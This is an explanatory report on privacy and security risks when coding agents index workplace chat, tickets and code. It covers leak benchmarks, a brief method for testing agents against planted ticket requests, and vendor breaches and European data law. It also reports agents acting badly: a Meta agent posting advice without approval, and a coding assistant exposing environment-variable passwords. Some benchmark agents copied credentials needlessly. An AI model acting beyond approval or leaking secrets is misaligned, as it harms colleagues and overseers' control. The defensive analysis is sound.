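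If victims noticed and reported every attack, a period with no reports would mean that the expected number of attacks in that period was probably no more than about three. If they noticed and reported only one in 20, that limit would be about 60. Nobody knows the real proportion, so a lack of reports doesn't rule out a modest number of successful attacks. It is evidence against attacks being both common and destructive, because companies tend to notice when someone uses their stolen credentials or publishes their data.

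Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by checking their own logs and publishing the results. Atlassian, for instance, may be able to search Rovo's logs for requests to outside addresses that contained text from tickets. Even if it found none, the published result would be better evidence than another demonstration.

A company can also measure its own exposure. Varonis advises customers to test periodically how their systems respond to planted requests. A security team could plant a harmless request in a test ticket, asking agents to contact an address the company controls, then have agents work on the ticket with realistic permissions and count how often they comply. The test should use made-up data and cover every way the agent can send data out, including comments and images. If agents ignored the request in all thirty attempts, that would be encouraging, but the true success rate for that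 kind of text could still be nearly 10%.

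## Leaks without an attacker, and the privacy of colleagues' messages

An agent can leak private data without an attacker. In the refund case, the pull request shows a private Slack thread to engineers who were never in the channel, even if the developer is honest and nobody has tampered with the tools or documents. A conversation is hard to trace once an agent has reworded it, so in *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced passwords and keys, which are easier to follow.

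### Following planted credentials through ordinary work

Li and colleagues planted made-up credentials in a test workspace, in places where real ones turn up, such as configuration files, database tables and internal web pages. An agent then did routine jobs there, like writing a deployment script or a status report. It worked through eight trusted MCP servers, which gave it tools including files, code history, a database, a browser and a command line. Each credential was a unique string, so software could detect by matching text whether the agent had copied it somewhere else.

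Of the 147 tasks, 108 could lead the agent to copy credentials, 27 were worded without directing it to credentials, and 12 were harmless controls. Five models worked through the tasks in several versions of the workspace, totaling 3,615 runs.

Some tasks require the agent to copy a secret. A request to copy everything in a project into a new folder includes the passwords, while a handover document for somebody's successor doesn't need the passwords themselves. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks this way before running any model. GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 81.0% of the runs where the task required it and in 13.5% of those where it didn't. The first figure is a reason to keep passwords out of project folders, since the agent was only following instructions. All five models sometimes copied credentials when the task didn't require it.

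| Model | Runs with needless copying | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

By one rough statistical measure, the route the data took accounted for about twice as much of the variation in needless copying of secrets across all five models as the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 copied secrets needlessly in 66.7% of runs when it moved information from a web page into a file or database, in 20.5% when it turned configuration files into scripts, in 2.6% when it wrote documentation, and in none when it reorganised files.

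Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because they mix secrets with ordinary content. An agent querying a database can request names and roles without the column of keys, but a web page arrives as one block of text, as does a Slack thread. If an engineer pastes a key into an incident discussion, it sits beside the explanation the agent needs.

The rates for needless copying are probably too high because the planted values included email addresses. In one task, GPT-5.4 copied an administrator's email address from a dashboard into a status report in all three runs, which many companies wouldn't mind. Other cases were plainly bad. When asked to summarize an internal site, the same model included up to three planted values, among them an API key and a service token. Li and colleagues also counted copying as needless when a request was ambiguous. Two outsiders later sorted the 147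 tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138.

The rates are too low in another respect, because the software looked only for exact text. It missed reworded secrets and would also have missed a summary of a private thread. When a language model reviewed 150 runs that had passed the check, it judged that 8% had disclosed something sensitive, though none contained a complete credential.

### Instructions and a guard on writing

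The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to copy secrets. Li and colleagues tried a general privacy reminder, then explicit rules for each kind of output, then detailed rules with examples of safe documents. The figures below include copying that the task required.

| Model | No instruction | Reminder | Explicit rules | Rules with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
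| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

Reminders had little effect, but specific rules helped a lot. With the most detailed rules, GPT-5.4's needless copying fell from 13.9% to 0.3% of runs across all the test workspaces, and it completed as many tasks as before. Any team can add such rules to its instruction file. But MiniMax-M2.7 still copied secrets in more than a quarter of runs with the same rules, so a team that changes models has to test the rules again.

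A guard outside the model doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Li and colleagues built one that uses a simple form of flow control: it recognises sensitive values the agent has read and removes them when the agent tries to write them elsewhere. They tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the browser route, the worst of the nine routes. Unsafe runs fell from 31 of 39 (79.5%) to 20 of 39 (51.3%), and the agent completed about as many tasks as without the guard.

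That's an improvement, but half the runs still leaked. The trial covered only one model and one route, and the guarded and unguarded runs used different versions of the test software. A guard that matches known strings wouldn't protect the refund thread, because the thread contains no password and the agent paraphrases it.

The researchers created all the tasks and matched them to real workflows only afterwards. The eight servers didn't include email, cloud storage, Slack or Jira. MCPHunt shows that agents copy secrets without being attacked, but a company can't infer its own leak rate from the results. To measure that rate, it could use the software Li and colleagues have published to run its usual tasks in a test project containing made-up keys.

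### Secrets in server logs

The MCP server can also expose data through careless programming, whatever the model does. For *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), Yan, Xu and colleagues scanned the source code of 10,655 servers and found a leakage risk in 1,317, or 12.4%. They checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed the risk in 192.

In 1,110 of these servers, the code wrote passwords, tokens or similar values to a log or the screen in readable form, and 628 did the same with personal details such as email addresses (some did both). At most 53, about 0.5% of all the servers scanned, let sensitive data flow into a tool's answer or an outside request. That count may include normal behaviour, since one of the published examples is a server that puts its key for Brave's search service into a request header, presumably to use Brave.

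A developer who turns on detailed logging to fix a broken connector may send an OAuth token to the company's central log store, where any engineer with access can copy it and use it. That engineer then has the developer's access to Slack, and permission checks would not distinguish between the two people.

The true number of faulty servers could be higher. Yan and colleagues report no missed cases, but the manual check they describe covered only flagged servers, so it couldn't have found faults in the others. Like the Astrix survey of credentials, their scan doesn't weight projects by use.

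### Can a model keep colleagues' information apart?

Passwords are recognizable as secrets, but whether a model should repeat a colleague's remark depends on who will read the answer. Several research teams have tested how well models judge this.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) contains 562 artificial workplace group chats written with the help of a language model. In each, an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team and has notes from that person's earlier private conversations. The notes might mention an illness that rules out late shifts. A colleague then asks an ordinary question about scheduling or travel. The assistant should say that the person can't work late on Tuesday, but not reveal the diagnosis.

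A group makes this harder because every private fact has to be suitable for every reader. Five private facts and 12 readers make 60 combinations, and a single unsuitable one is a leak. In a comparison where the assistant had been told who shouldn't learn the information, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of one-to-one chats and 26.7% of group chats. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models did worse in groups.

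In the main test, the assistant had no such warning and had to work out what was private. GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of chats. A strict privacy instruction cut this to 9.3%, but it also cut the share of answers that made use of the person's real needs from 82.0% to 65.8%. A step-by-step check of who should know what was a better compromise, with leaks in 12.9% of chats and 71.9% of answers making use of those needs.

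Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present and who already knew the secret. Small models often lost track of the people. The strongest models usually kept track, but they sometimes disclosed the information even when they had answered every question correctly, including whether the group should hear it. Better understanding alone may not solve the problem. The test is strict because it counts any disclosure as a leak, even if real colleagues might have been happy to share the information. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also do better.

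*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated company tasks in which they retrieve a lot of internal material and have to pass on the essential part. Privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9% across leading models. The more useful agents often committed more violations, which makes sense because an agent that includes more detail will more often include something it should have left out. A buyer who compares products only on how complete their answers are may choose the one that shares too much.

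*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the model as a gatekeeper. Several simulated employees ask one agent about protected records, such as salaries, that only some of them may see. Some of those without permission lie about their authority, so the results partly measure resistance to deception. The paper tests 26 models, and the scores below, out of 100, show how much their behavior differs.

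| Model | Protects restricted records | Helps people who are entitled to them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protects records partly by refusing people who should have them. GLM-5.3 does well both at protecting records and at giving them to people who should have them, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Protection tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A coding agent may work on one ticket for much longer than ten rounds.

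Permission mirroring can keep a record like a salary from reaching the model. It doesn't help with the chats in MuPPET, where the assistant has good reason to receive information about the illness and has to decide what to tell the others.

None of these tests covers a coding agent that reads tickets, chat and code together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agent privacy, found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. Without one, a team has to guess how leak rates from separate tests combine.

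### Documented cases at work

The best-known workplace incident happened at Meta in March 2026. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the colleague followed the advice, and some engineers then gained access to systems they had no permission to see.

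Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The sequence of events comes from internal messages and an incident report that The Information saw, which are good evidence but go well beyond Meta's public statement. Some later accounts don't separate the two. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* says Meta confirmed that the agent itself exposed code, business strategies and data about users. It also reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that Meta gave it the second-highest severity rating. Those details are plausible, but ComplexDiscovery got them from other outlets.

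In the more direct account, the agent gave bad advice and a person acted on it, but the agent didn't open the restricted data to anyone itself. A rule that agents can't post without approval would have stopped the agent from posting the advice, though the engineer might have found it convincing and passed it on.

A second incident at Meta bears more directly on the privacy of colleagues' messages. In April 2026, the company began tracking activity on employees' work laptops to gather AI training data, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. In June, WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that people across the company had been able to access the collected data. According to documents WIRED saw, it included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". Employees wrote on internal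 forums that they had warned of this, and asked how Meta's privacy reviews had missed it.

Meta paused the programme, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. By September the company had suspended it, following the leak and protests by workers, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The published reports show who could have opened the data, but don't include the number of people who did. Like a shared index, the programme copied private conversations into a new store with its own access rules, although it wasn't a context layer. When those rules were wrong, the restrictions on the original conversations didn't protect the copies.

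Data from different customers can also mix by accident. MCPHunt mentions a flaw in Asana's MCP server that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations because the server didn't properly separate customers' data. An organisation's data could have been exposed even if the permissions in its own Asana account were set perfectly.

The evidence for other cases is thinner. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Although MCPHunt's results make this plausible, an agent's confession is weak evidence because models can give convincing but mistaken accounts of their own actions. A log of the commands would be better evidence.

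These incidents don't show how often honest use causes leaks. Companies rarely disclose internal leaks, and both Meta cases became public because somebody spoke to journalists. A smaller company may never find out that one team has been shown another's private thread.

### When an open message turns up in an answer

Permission systems treat a message as either open or closed to a person, but people have more specific expectations about how their information will be used. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that using information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where someone shared it violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

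In Nissenbaum's later work, a flow of information has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing one part can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Suppose an engineer on night duty during the refund outage writes in an open channel that a new medicine is making it hard to concentrate, and asks somebody to take over. Four hundred people can read the channel, but perhaps six are awake. Months later, a manager asks an agent why the outage lasted so long.

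| | In the channel that night | In the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The engineer | The agent |
| Recipient | Colleagues on duty | The manager |
| Person concerned | The engineer | The engineer |
| Information | Trouble concentrating because of a medicine | The same |
| Terms | To arrange cover for the night | To explain a failure |

The manager belongs to the channel and could have scrolled back to the message at any time, so mirroring would allow the answer. The engineer would still have good reason to feel exposed. Before the team had the agent, old messages were partly protected because nobody would bother to look for them, much like the Google Drive files that anyone with the link could open. A context layer removes that protection by design, since teams buy it to find forgotten messages.

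Slack's search box could already find the message, but only if a person thought to search for the engineer or the medicine. Here the manager asked about an outage, and the agent brought up the engineer's health unprompted. The agent may also combine the message with a late code review and a missed meeting, and suggest a pattern that no colleague had noticed.

*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes the person whose data a system reveals from the person who sees it, "maliciously or by accident". Most controls in a context layer apply to the person who sees the data. An engineer whose message is quoted by an agent has no part in these controls and usually won't know about the quotation.

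Filtering by topic would help with some of these cases. An agent fixing the refund bug needs the information that the old check froze the service, but not details of anyone's health. A context layer could extract the technical cause from a thread and leave out remarks about people, though it might lose an important detail. It could also notify people when an agent quotes their messages, so the company would quickly learn which uses its staff find intrusive.

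### Direct messages, retention and training

Direct messages are the clearest example of how little say colleagues have over what an agent reads. Slack asks for consent only from the person who connects the agent, so if Ana connects a coding agent and Ben doesn't, the agent can still read everything Ben has written to Ana in direct messages. A company can avoid this by refusing the direct-message scope for everyone. Coding work would probably suffer little, since a decision that affects a whole team should be recorded where the team can find it.

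Retention raises a similar problem. Slack bans storing search results and Unblocked deletes disconnected data, but neither policy lets Ben remove a message from the session history on Ana's laptop. Notes that outlast the conversation are a harder problem. Unblocked's shared memories can record an unverified correction as one person's claim, so a casual remark in an open channel could become a lasting note with somebody's name on it.

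The promises about training are clearer, since Unblocked and Slack both forbid it. But a buyer needs separate terms for how long the company that runs the model keeps the text and which of its staff may read it to investigate misuse, because a ban on training covers neither. The promises also apply only to vendors. Meta, as an employer, decided to use its own staff's activity for training in its tracking programme, and no clause in a vendor's contract would have prevented that.

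### What European law requires of employers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), messages that identify an employee are personal data, whether the channel is open or private. The employer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for it. A vendor is normally a processor, which may act only on the employer's instructions. If the vendor used the messages to train models for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal justification.

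Employers can't easily rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. European regulators took this view in their joint *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*. Most companies would instead have to show that they have a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that employees' interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Necessity is hard to show for context layers, because the benefit of chat to coding agents is still unproven. An employer that connects every channel based on a vendor's figures has a weak case. Its case is much stronger if it starts with tickets and adds chat only when agents' mistakes justify it. This gradual approach also makes sense for engineering, and it produces the evidence the law requires.

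The GDPR also restricts new uses of old data. A company must consider the setting in which it collected the data and how the new use could affect the people concerned when deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. This is close to Nissenbaum's test. Giving a coding agent the reason for a design decision would probably pass. Using the same index to rank engineers by how often incident threads mention them probably wouldn't, and would need its own justification. This is a practical risk because people can use the same tool to find out who knows most about a service and who causes the most trouble.

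Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or trade-union membership. To use it, an employer needs one of the specific exceptions in the law as well as a legitimate interest. Since people mention illness in ordinary work channels, no company can keep all such data out of an index. But it can at least leave out channels for personnel matters, union business and social chat, which have little to do with fixing code.

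Employees also have a right to know how their employer uses their data. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had dismissed him after reading his messages on a work account. The court held that the Romanian courts should have examined whether he was told about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A sentence about "AI tools" in a staff handbook would give employees little notice that agents can search years of their conversations.

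Before processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, the employer must carry out an impact assessment. Regulators list nine criteria, and meeting two is normally enough to require an assessment. A context layer for a large team seems to meet at least three, because it combines sets of data, uses new technology and handles data about employees, whom the regulators count as vulnerable. National rules can add further requirements. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, which plausibly include an index that records who wrote and reviewed what.

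In June 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations on relying on legitimate interests to develop AI systems, which matter most to an employer that wants to train a model on staff messages. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and in a January 2026 report on agentic AI its Information Commissioner's Office warned about purposes defined so broadly that they allow almost any task, and about agents processing more personal information than a task needs. A context layer makes both problems more likely, because its selling point is that nobody has to predict what an agent will look for. The UK report sets out early thinking and isn't formal guidance, and neither document gives detailed rules for coding agents that read workplace chat.

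An accidental disclosure can legally be a personal data breach, even if there is no attacker and the data never leaves the company. If an agent puts the night-duty engineer's remark about medicine into a pull request, the employer may have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put the engineer at risk. The remark would be harder to remove if it had also entered the commit history, because everyone who had downloaded the repository since then would have a copy.

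## What happens when the company holding the data or tokens is breached

A firm that runs a context layer holds a copy of its customers' data, tokens for their accounts, or both. An attacker who breaks into the firm can steal a customer's private messages and code even if the customer's staff and agents did nothing wrong. The best-documented breaches happened at firms that sell other software, but their products stored the same kinds of tokens.

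### From an office suite to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai launched an office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Like an engineering context layer, this consumer product asked for access to people's other applications so that its agents could work in them. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, wasn't a customer, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently allowed.

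The statements from Context.ai and Vercel (2026) cover most of what followed:

1. In February 2026, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole work credentials. This part comes from the security firm Hudson Rock. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* noted on 21 April that Context.ai hadn't explained how the attacker first got in.
2. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It stopped the intrusion, hired investigators, told one customer and shut the office suite down. It didn't realise until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.
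3. The attacker used a stolen token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often include passwords and keys for other services.

Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April and closed it on 16 October. It first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of further accounts, but its bulletin doesn't give a total. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) puts the time from first infection to disclosure at about two months, correcting its earlier figure of 22 months.

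The customers whose variables leaked may never have heard of Context.ai. A company that carefully reviews its suppliers can still lose data because an employee at one of them tried a new tool.

Replacing the stolen credentials also takes work. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500 to check. Deleting the projects doesn't revoke the keys, which still work on other services. One customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI had warned of a leaked key that the customer had kept only in Vercel. The report is unverified, but it's a good reason to act on such warnings at once.

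### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

The Vercel attack ran through one employee's token. A theft the year before involved the tokens of a vendor's customers in bulk.

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It can connect to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. Salesloft, which owns Drift, says in its *Trust Center* that an attacker had access to the Salesloft GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software.

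*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Not all of them necessarily lost data, but a breach at one firm can put many others at risk when it holds their tokens.

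The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and other credentials. A stolen copy of engineering chat would probably be at least as useful for finding them. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 28% of the leaks recorded inside companies were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of those as critical, compared with 43.7% of leaks found only in code. The ratings are its own, and it sells software that finds exposed credentials, but its explanation is convincing: people paste keys into chat when they're trying to fix something urgently, as they might during the refund outage. A company should therefore find and replace any credentials in its channels and tickets before it lets a vendor index the text.

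The Drift attacker took the records from Salesforce, which shows that even a vendor that leaves data with its owner and makes only live queries can still expose everything its stored tokens can reach. Live queries do make a theft easier to stop and investigate, though. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the attacker's access on 20 August by revoking Drift's tokens, and Salesforce's logs still showed the queries even though the attacker had deleted the jobs that ran them. If somebody copies a shared index, nobody can revoke the copy, and the source systems' logs will show only the vendor's normal reading.

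The early advice to customers was too reassuring. Google first reported that, as Salesloft had indicated, the campaign hadn't affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told all customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Context.ai and Vercel also found more victims after their first count. A customer who hears of a breach at a vendor should revoke every token the vendor holds before finding out which ones the attacker took.

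Revoking access after a breach is easier with OAuth than with API keys. Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in the product they had connected it to.

### Asana's own MCP server

A company can avoid adding another vendor by using the MCP server of the firm that already holds its data. This means one fewer possible target, but the MCP server can also have faults.

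Asana, which makes project-management software, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data, including project details, discussions and uploaded files, to MCP users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), the bug seems to have been there since the release, and Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited it or seen another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

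Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, according to Lyons in The Register. Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug, and asked them to delete any data that belonged to somebody else. Customers then had to reconnect by hand.

Asana stressed that nobody had hacked it, but that matters less to a customer than whether a stranger could read its projects. The fault affected only organisations with at least one user of the MCP server, so a company that waited five weeks before trying the new server would have avoided it. Waiting a month or two before connecting sensitive projects to any new MCP server seems sensible.

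### Keys in public configuration files

Companies also expose their own tokens. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in files that configure MCP connections on public GitHub, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Ganesan and others cite GitGuardian's count.

The count of 2,117 working secrets is probably a minimum, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of credential. But most of them wouldn't have given a thief access to anyone's private messages. Four of the five most common types GitGuardian lists are keys for Google, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave, which are mostly used to search or read the web. Together they made up about 53%, and a thief could use them to run up a bill. The fifth type, connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, made up another 14%, or nearly 300 if that percentage refers to working secrets. These are more worrying because they can give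 direct access to a company's data.

Official instructions are partly responsible. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides tell developers to put keys directly in the configuration file, which then goes into the repository. Even unpublished files are risky. Trail of Bits warns that malware can look for them in predictable places, and that automatic backups may copy them to cloud storage.

### Which measures would have helped

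The comparison below covers five common safeguards. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, which leave out some details, such as the exact permissions each token had.

| Measure | Context.ai and Vercel | Salesloft Drift | Asana | Public configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scopes | Yes, the token would have opened less of the Google account | Partly, by keeping old support cases out of reach | Partly, by limiting what MCP users could reach | Yes |
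| Shorter token life | Only if the token expired before the attacker used it | Little, if the attacker could fetch new ones | No | Yes, for files found later |
| Administrator approval of apps | Yes, by refusing "Allow All" | No, customers wanted the connection | Yes, for customers that blocked MCP | Little |
| Encryption | Only for variables marked "sensitive" | Little, since Drift had to use the tokens | No | Yes, with keys in a secrets manager |
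| Hosting by the customer | Yes, for tokens held by Context.ai | Yes, with no central store to rob | Yes, with no other customers on the server | No |

Administrator approval would have been the easiest way to prevent the Vercel incident. Trend Micro recommends treating every app that receives an OAuth token as a vendor with lasting access to company data, and reviewing it periodically. Trend Micro sells security products, but its advice is reasonable because such access can continue after an employee changes their password, and few companies review it after granting it. Some products already support this control. Asana, for example, lets administrators block an MCP client, in which case the user has to ask for permission. Approval would not have helped Drift's customers, however, because it can't reveal that an attacker is already inside a vendor the company trusts.

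Short-lived tokens work best against old leaks. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. None would have if they had expired after 90 days. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how attackers used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens from LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models. The attackers also published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from people who installed it.

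Short token lifetimes help much less when an attacker stays inside the vendor's systems. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the Drift breach, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. An attacker who could read the token store for that long could collect each new token.

The connected services might also have stopped much of the Drift theft by accepting Drift's tokens only from known network addresses. Salesloft advised customers that genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, while many of the attacker's connections came through Tor, a network that hides where a user is. The restriction would have blocked those connections. Slack offers an optional limit of this kind for apps that use its MCP server. An attacker could still work from the vendor's own machines, but would have to remain there during the theft, which would give the vendor more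 chance to notice.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company stored all customers' environment variables encrypted. Trend Micro describes the non-sensitive ones as unencrypted, but Vercel reported that the attacker decrypted them, which suggests that Rauch was right. The encryption didn't protect customers because the attacker had enough access to Vercel's running systems to decrypt these variables.

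Something similar happened at Railway, another hosting company, in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that an attacker obtained and decrypted customer variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit.

Variables that Vercel customers had marked as sensitive appear to have stayed safe, because Vercel's dashboard and internal tools couldn't read them back once they were entered. But customers had to choose this setting for each variable. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

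A context layer can't protect its index that way, since it has to read the text. But it could protect its tokens by keeping them in a separate component that calls Slack or Jira itself, much as Ganesan proposes for agents' keys. An intruder in the search service could then misuse that component while inside, but couldn't steal the tokens. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's product works this way, because tokens can be "encrypted at rest" without this separation.

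### Certificates and promises of isolation

Vendors usually answer concerns about breaches with outside audits. Salesloft's security page lists yearly audits and penetration tests alongside its account of the Drift theft, but it doesn't show which of these checks were in place in 2025. Even a good audit can't rule out a password being stolen later, and it may not cover every product. A buyer should check that the audit covered the system that stores customers' tokens, not just the vendor's main application.

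Isolation is a stronger response, and it partly worked in the Drift case. Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft had kept Drift separate from its main application, where investigators found only limited signs that the attacker had looked around. This left customers who used only the main product better off. But separating the two products did not protect Drift customers whose tokens the attacker could take together.

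NEAR AI sells confidential computing, a more ambitious kind of isolation that uses special hardware to keep data private even from the company running the server. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have watched users' requests on the affected server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that didn't use the special hardware. A buyer therefore needs to check which parts of a service the isolation covers, and even in those parts the software still handles readable text.

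Under "zero data retention", a company that runs a model agrees not to keep the text it receives. The company can keep this promise while an attacker copies each prompt as it arrives. In November 2026, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such companies, dropped three of them after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts there. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 125 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach particular models, lost their eligibility for zero data retention.

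### How much risk another vendor adds

Several firms that serve developers were breached in autumn 2026. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers three of them. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an October breach at the service behind the coding agent OpenCode may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for AI providers. Many thieves want such keys so they can run AI models at someone else's expense (Arghire, 2026). They may have little interest in a team's old Slack threads, but a context layer's token store would still attract them if it also held customers' model keys.

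Nobody has published a reliable breach rate for these vendors. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes customers' tokens, and the breaches are independent. A company with n vendors then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one such breach per year, which is about 10% with ten vendors and 39% with fifty. Adding one more vendor raises that chance only slightly, but it can raise the potential loss much more if the vendor is a context layer with access to ten systems.

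A company can reduce the loss from a breach at the vendor by limiting what the vendor's tokens can access. A context layer that covers only tickets, code and open engineering channels is much less valuable to a thief than one that also covers finance documents and direct messages.

### Running the context layer in-house

The surest way to keep tokens out of a vendor's breach is for customers to run the software on their own servers. Context.ai reports that the attack didn't affect its business product, which customers run in their own environments. Unblocked offers Enterprise customers the same option. To steal tokens from 700 companies, an attacker would then have to break into each one or attack them through the vendor's software updates.

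The second route is plausible, as the malicious LiteLLM release showed. A customer can lower the risk by testing updates before installing them and by blocking the context layer from contacting any outside address it doesn't need. But testing delays updates, which leaves known flaws open for longer, so the customer needs people who can tell an urgent security fix from an ordinary release.

Many companies don't secure their own servers well. GitGuardian found thousands of self-hosted GitLab installations and stores of software images on the open web without proper access controls. They contained 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 still worked. Even a large technology firm can fail to protect its server. GitGuardian says that in October 2025 a criminal group copied 28,000 repositories from a GitLab server that Red Hat used for its consulting business, affecting about 800 organisations.

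Tokens are no safer on developers' machines and build servers. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 infected machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 59% were build servers, which many people in a company may share.

In-house hosting therefore suits a company with a security team that can install urgent fixes within days and watch the logs. A bank or a medical firm may have the staff and a strong reason to do it. A small team without a security engineer is probably safer with a hosted product, if it keeps the scopes narrow and leaves out the most sensitive sources. Either way, each prompt goes to an outside firm unless the company also runs the model itself.
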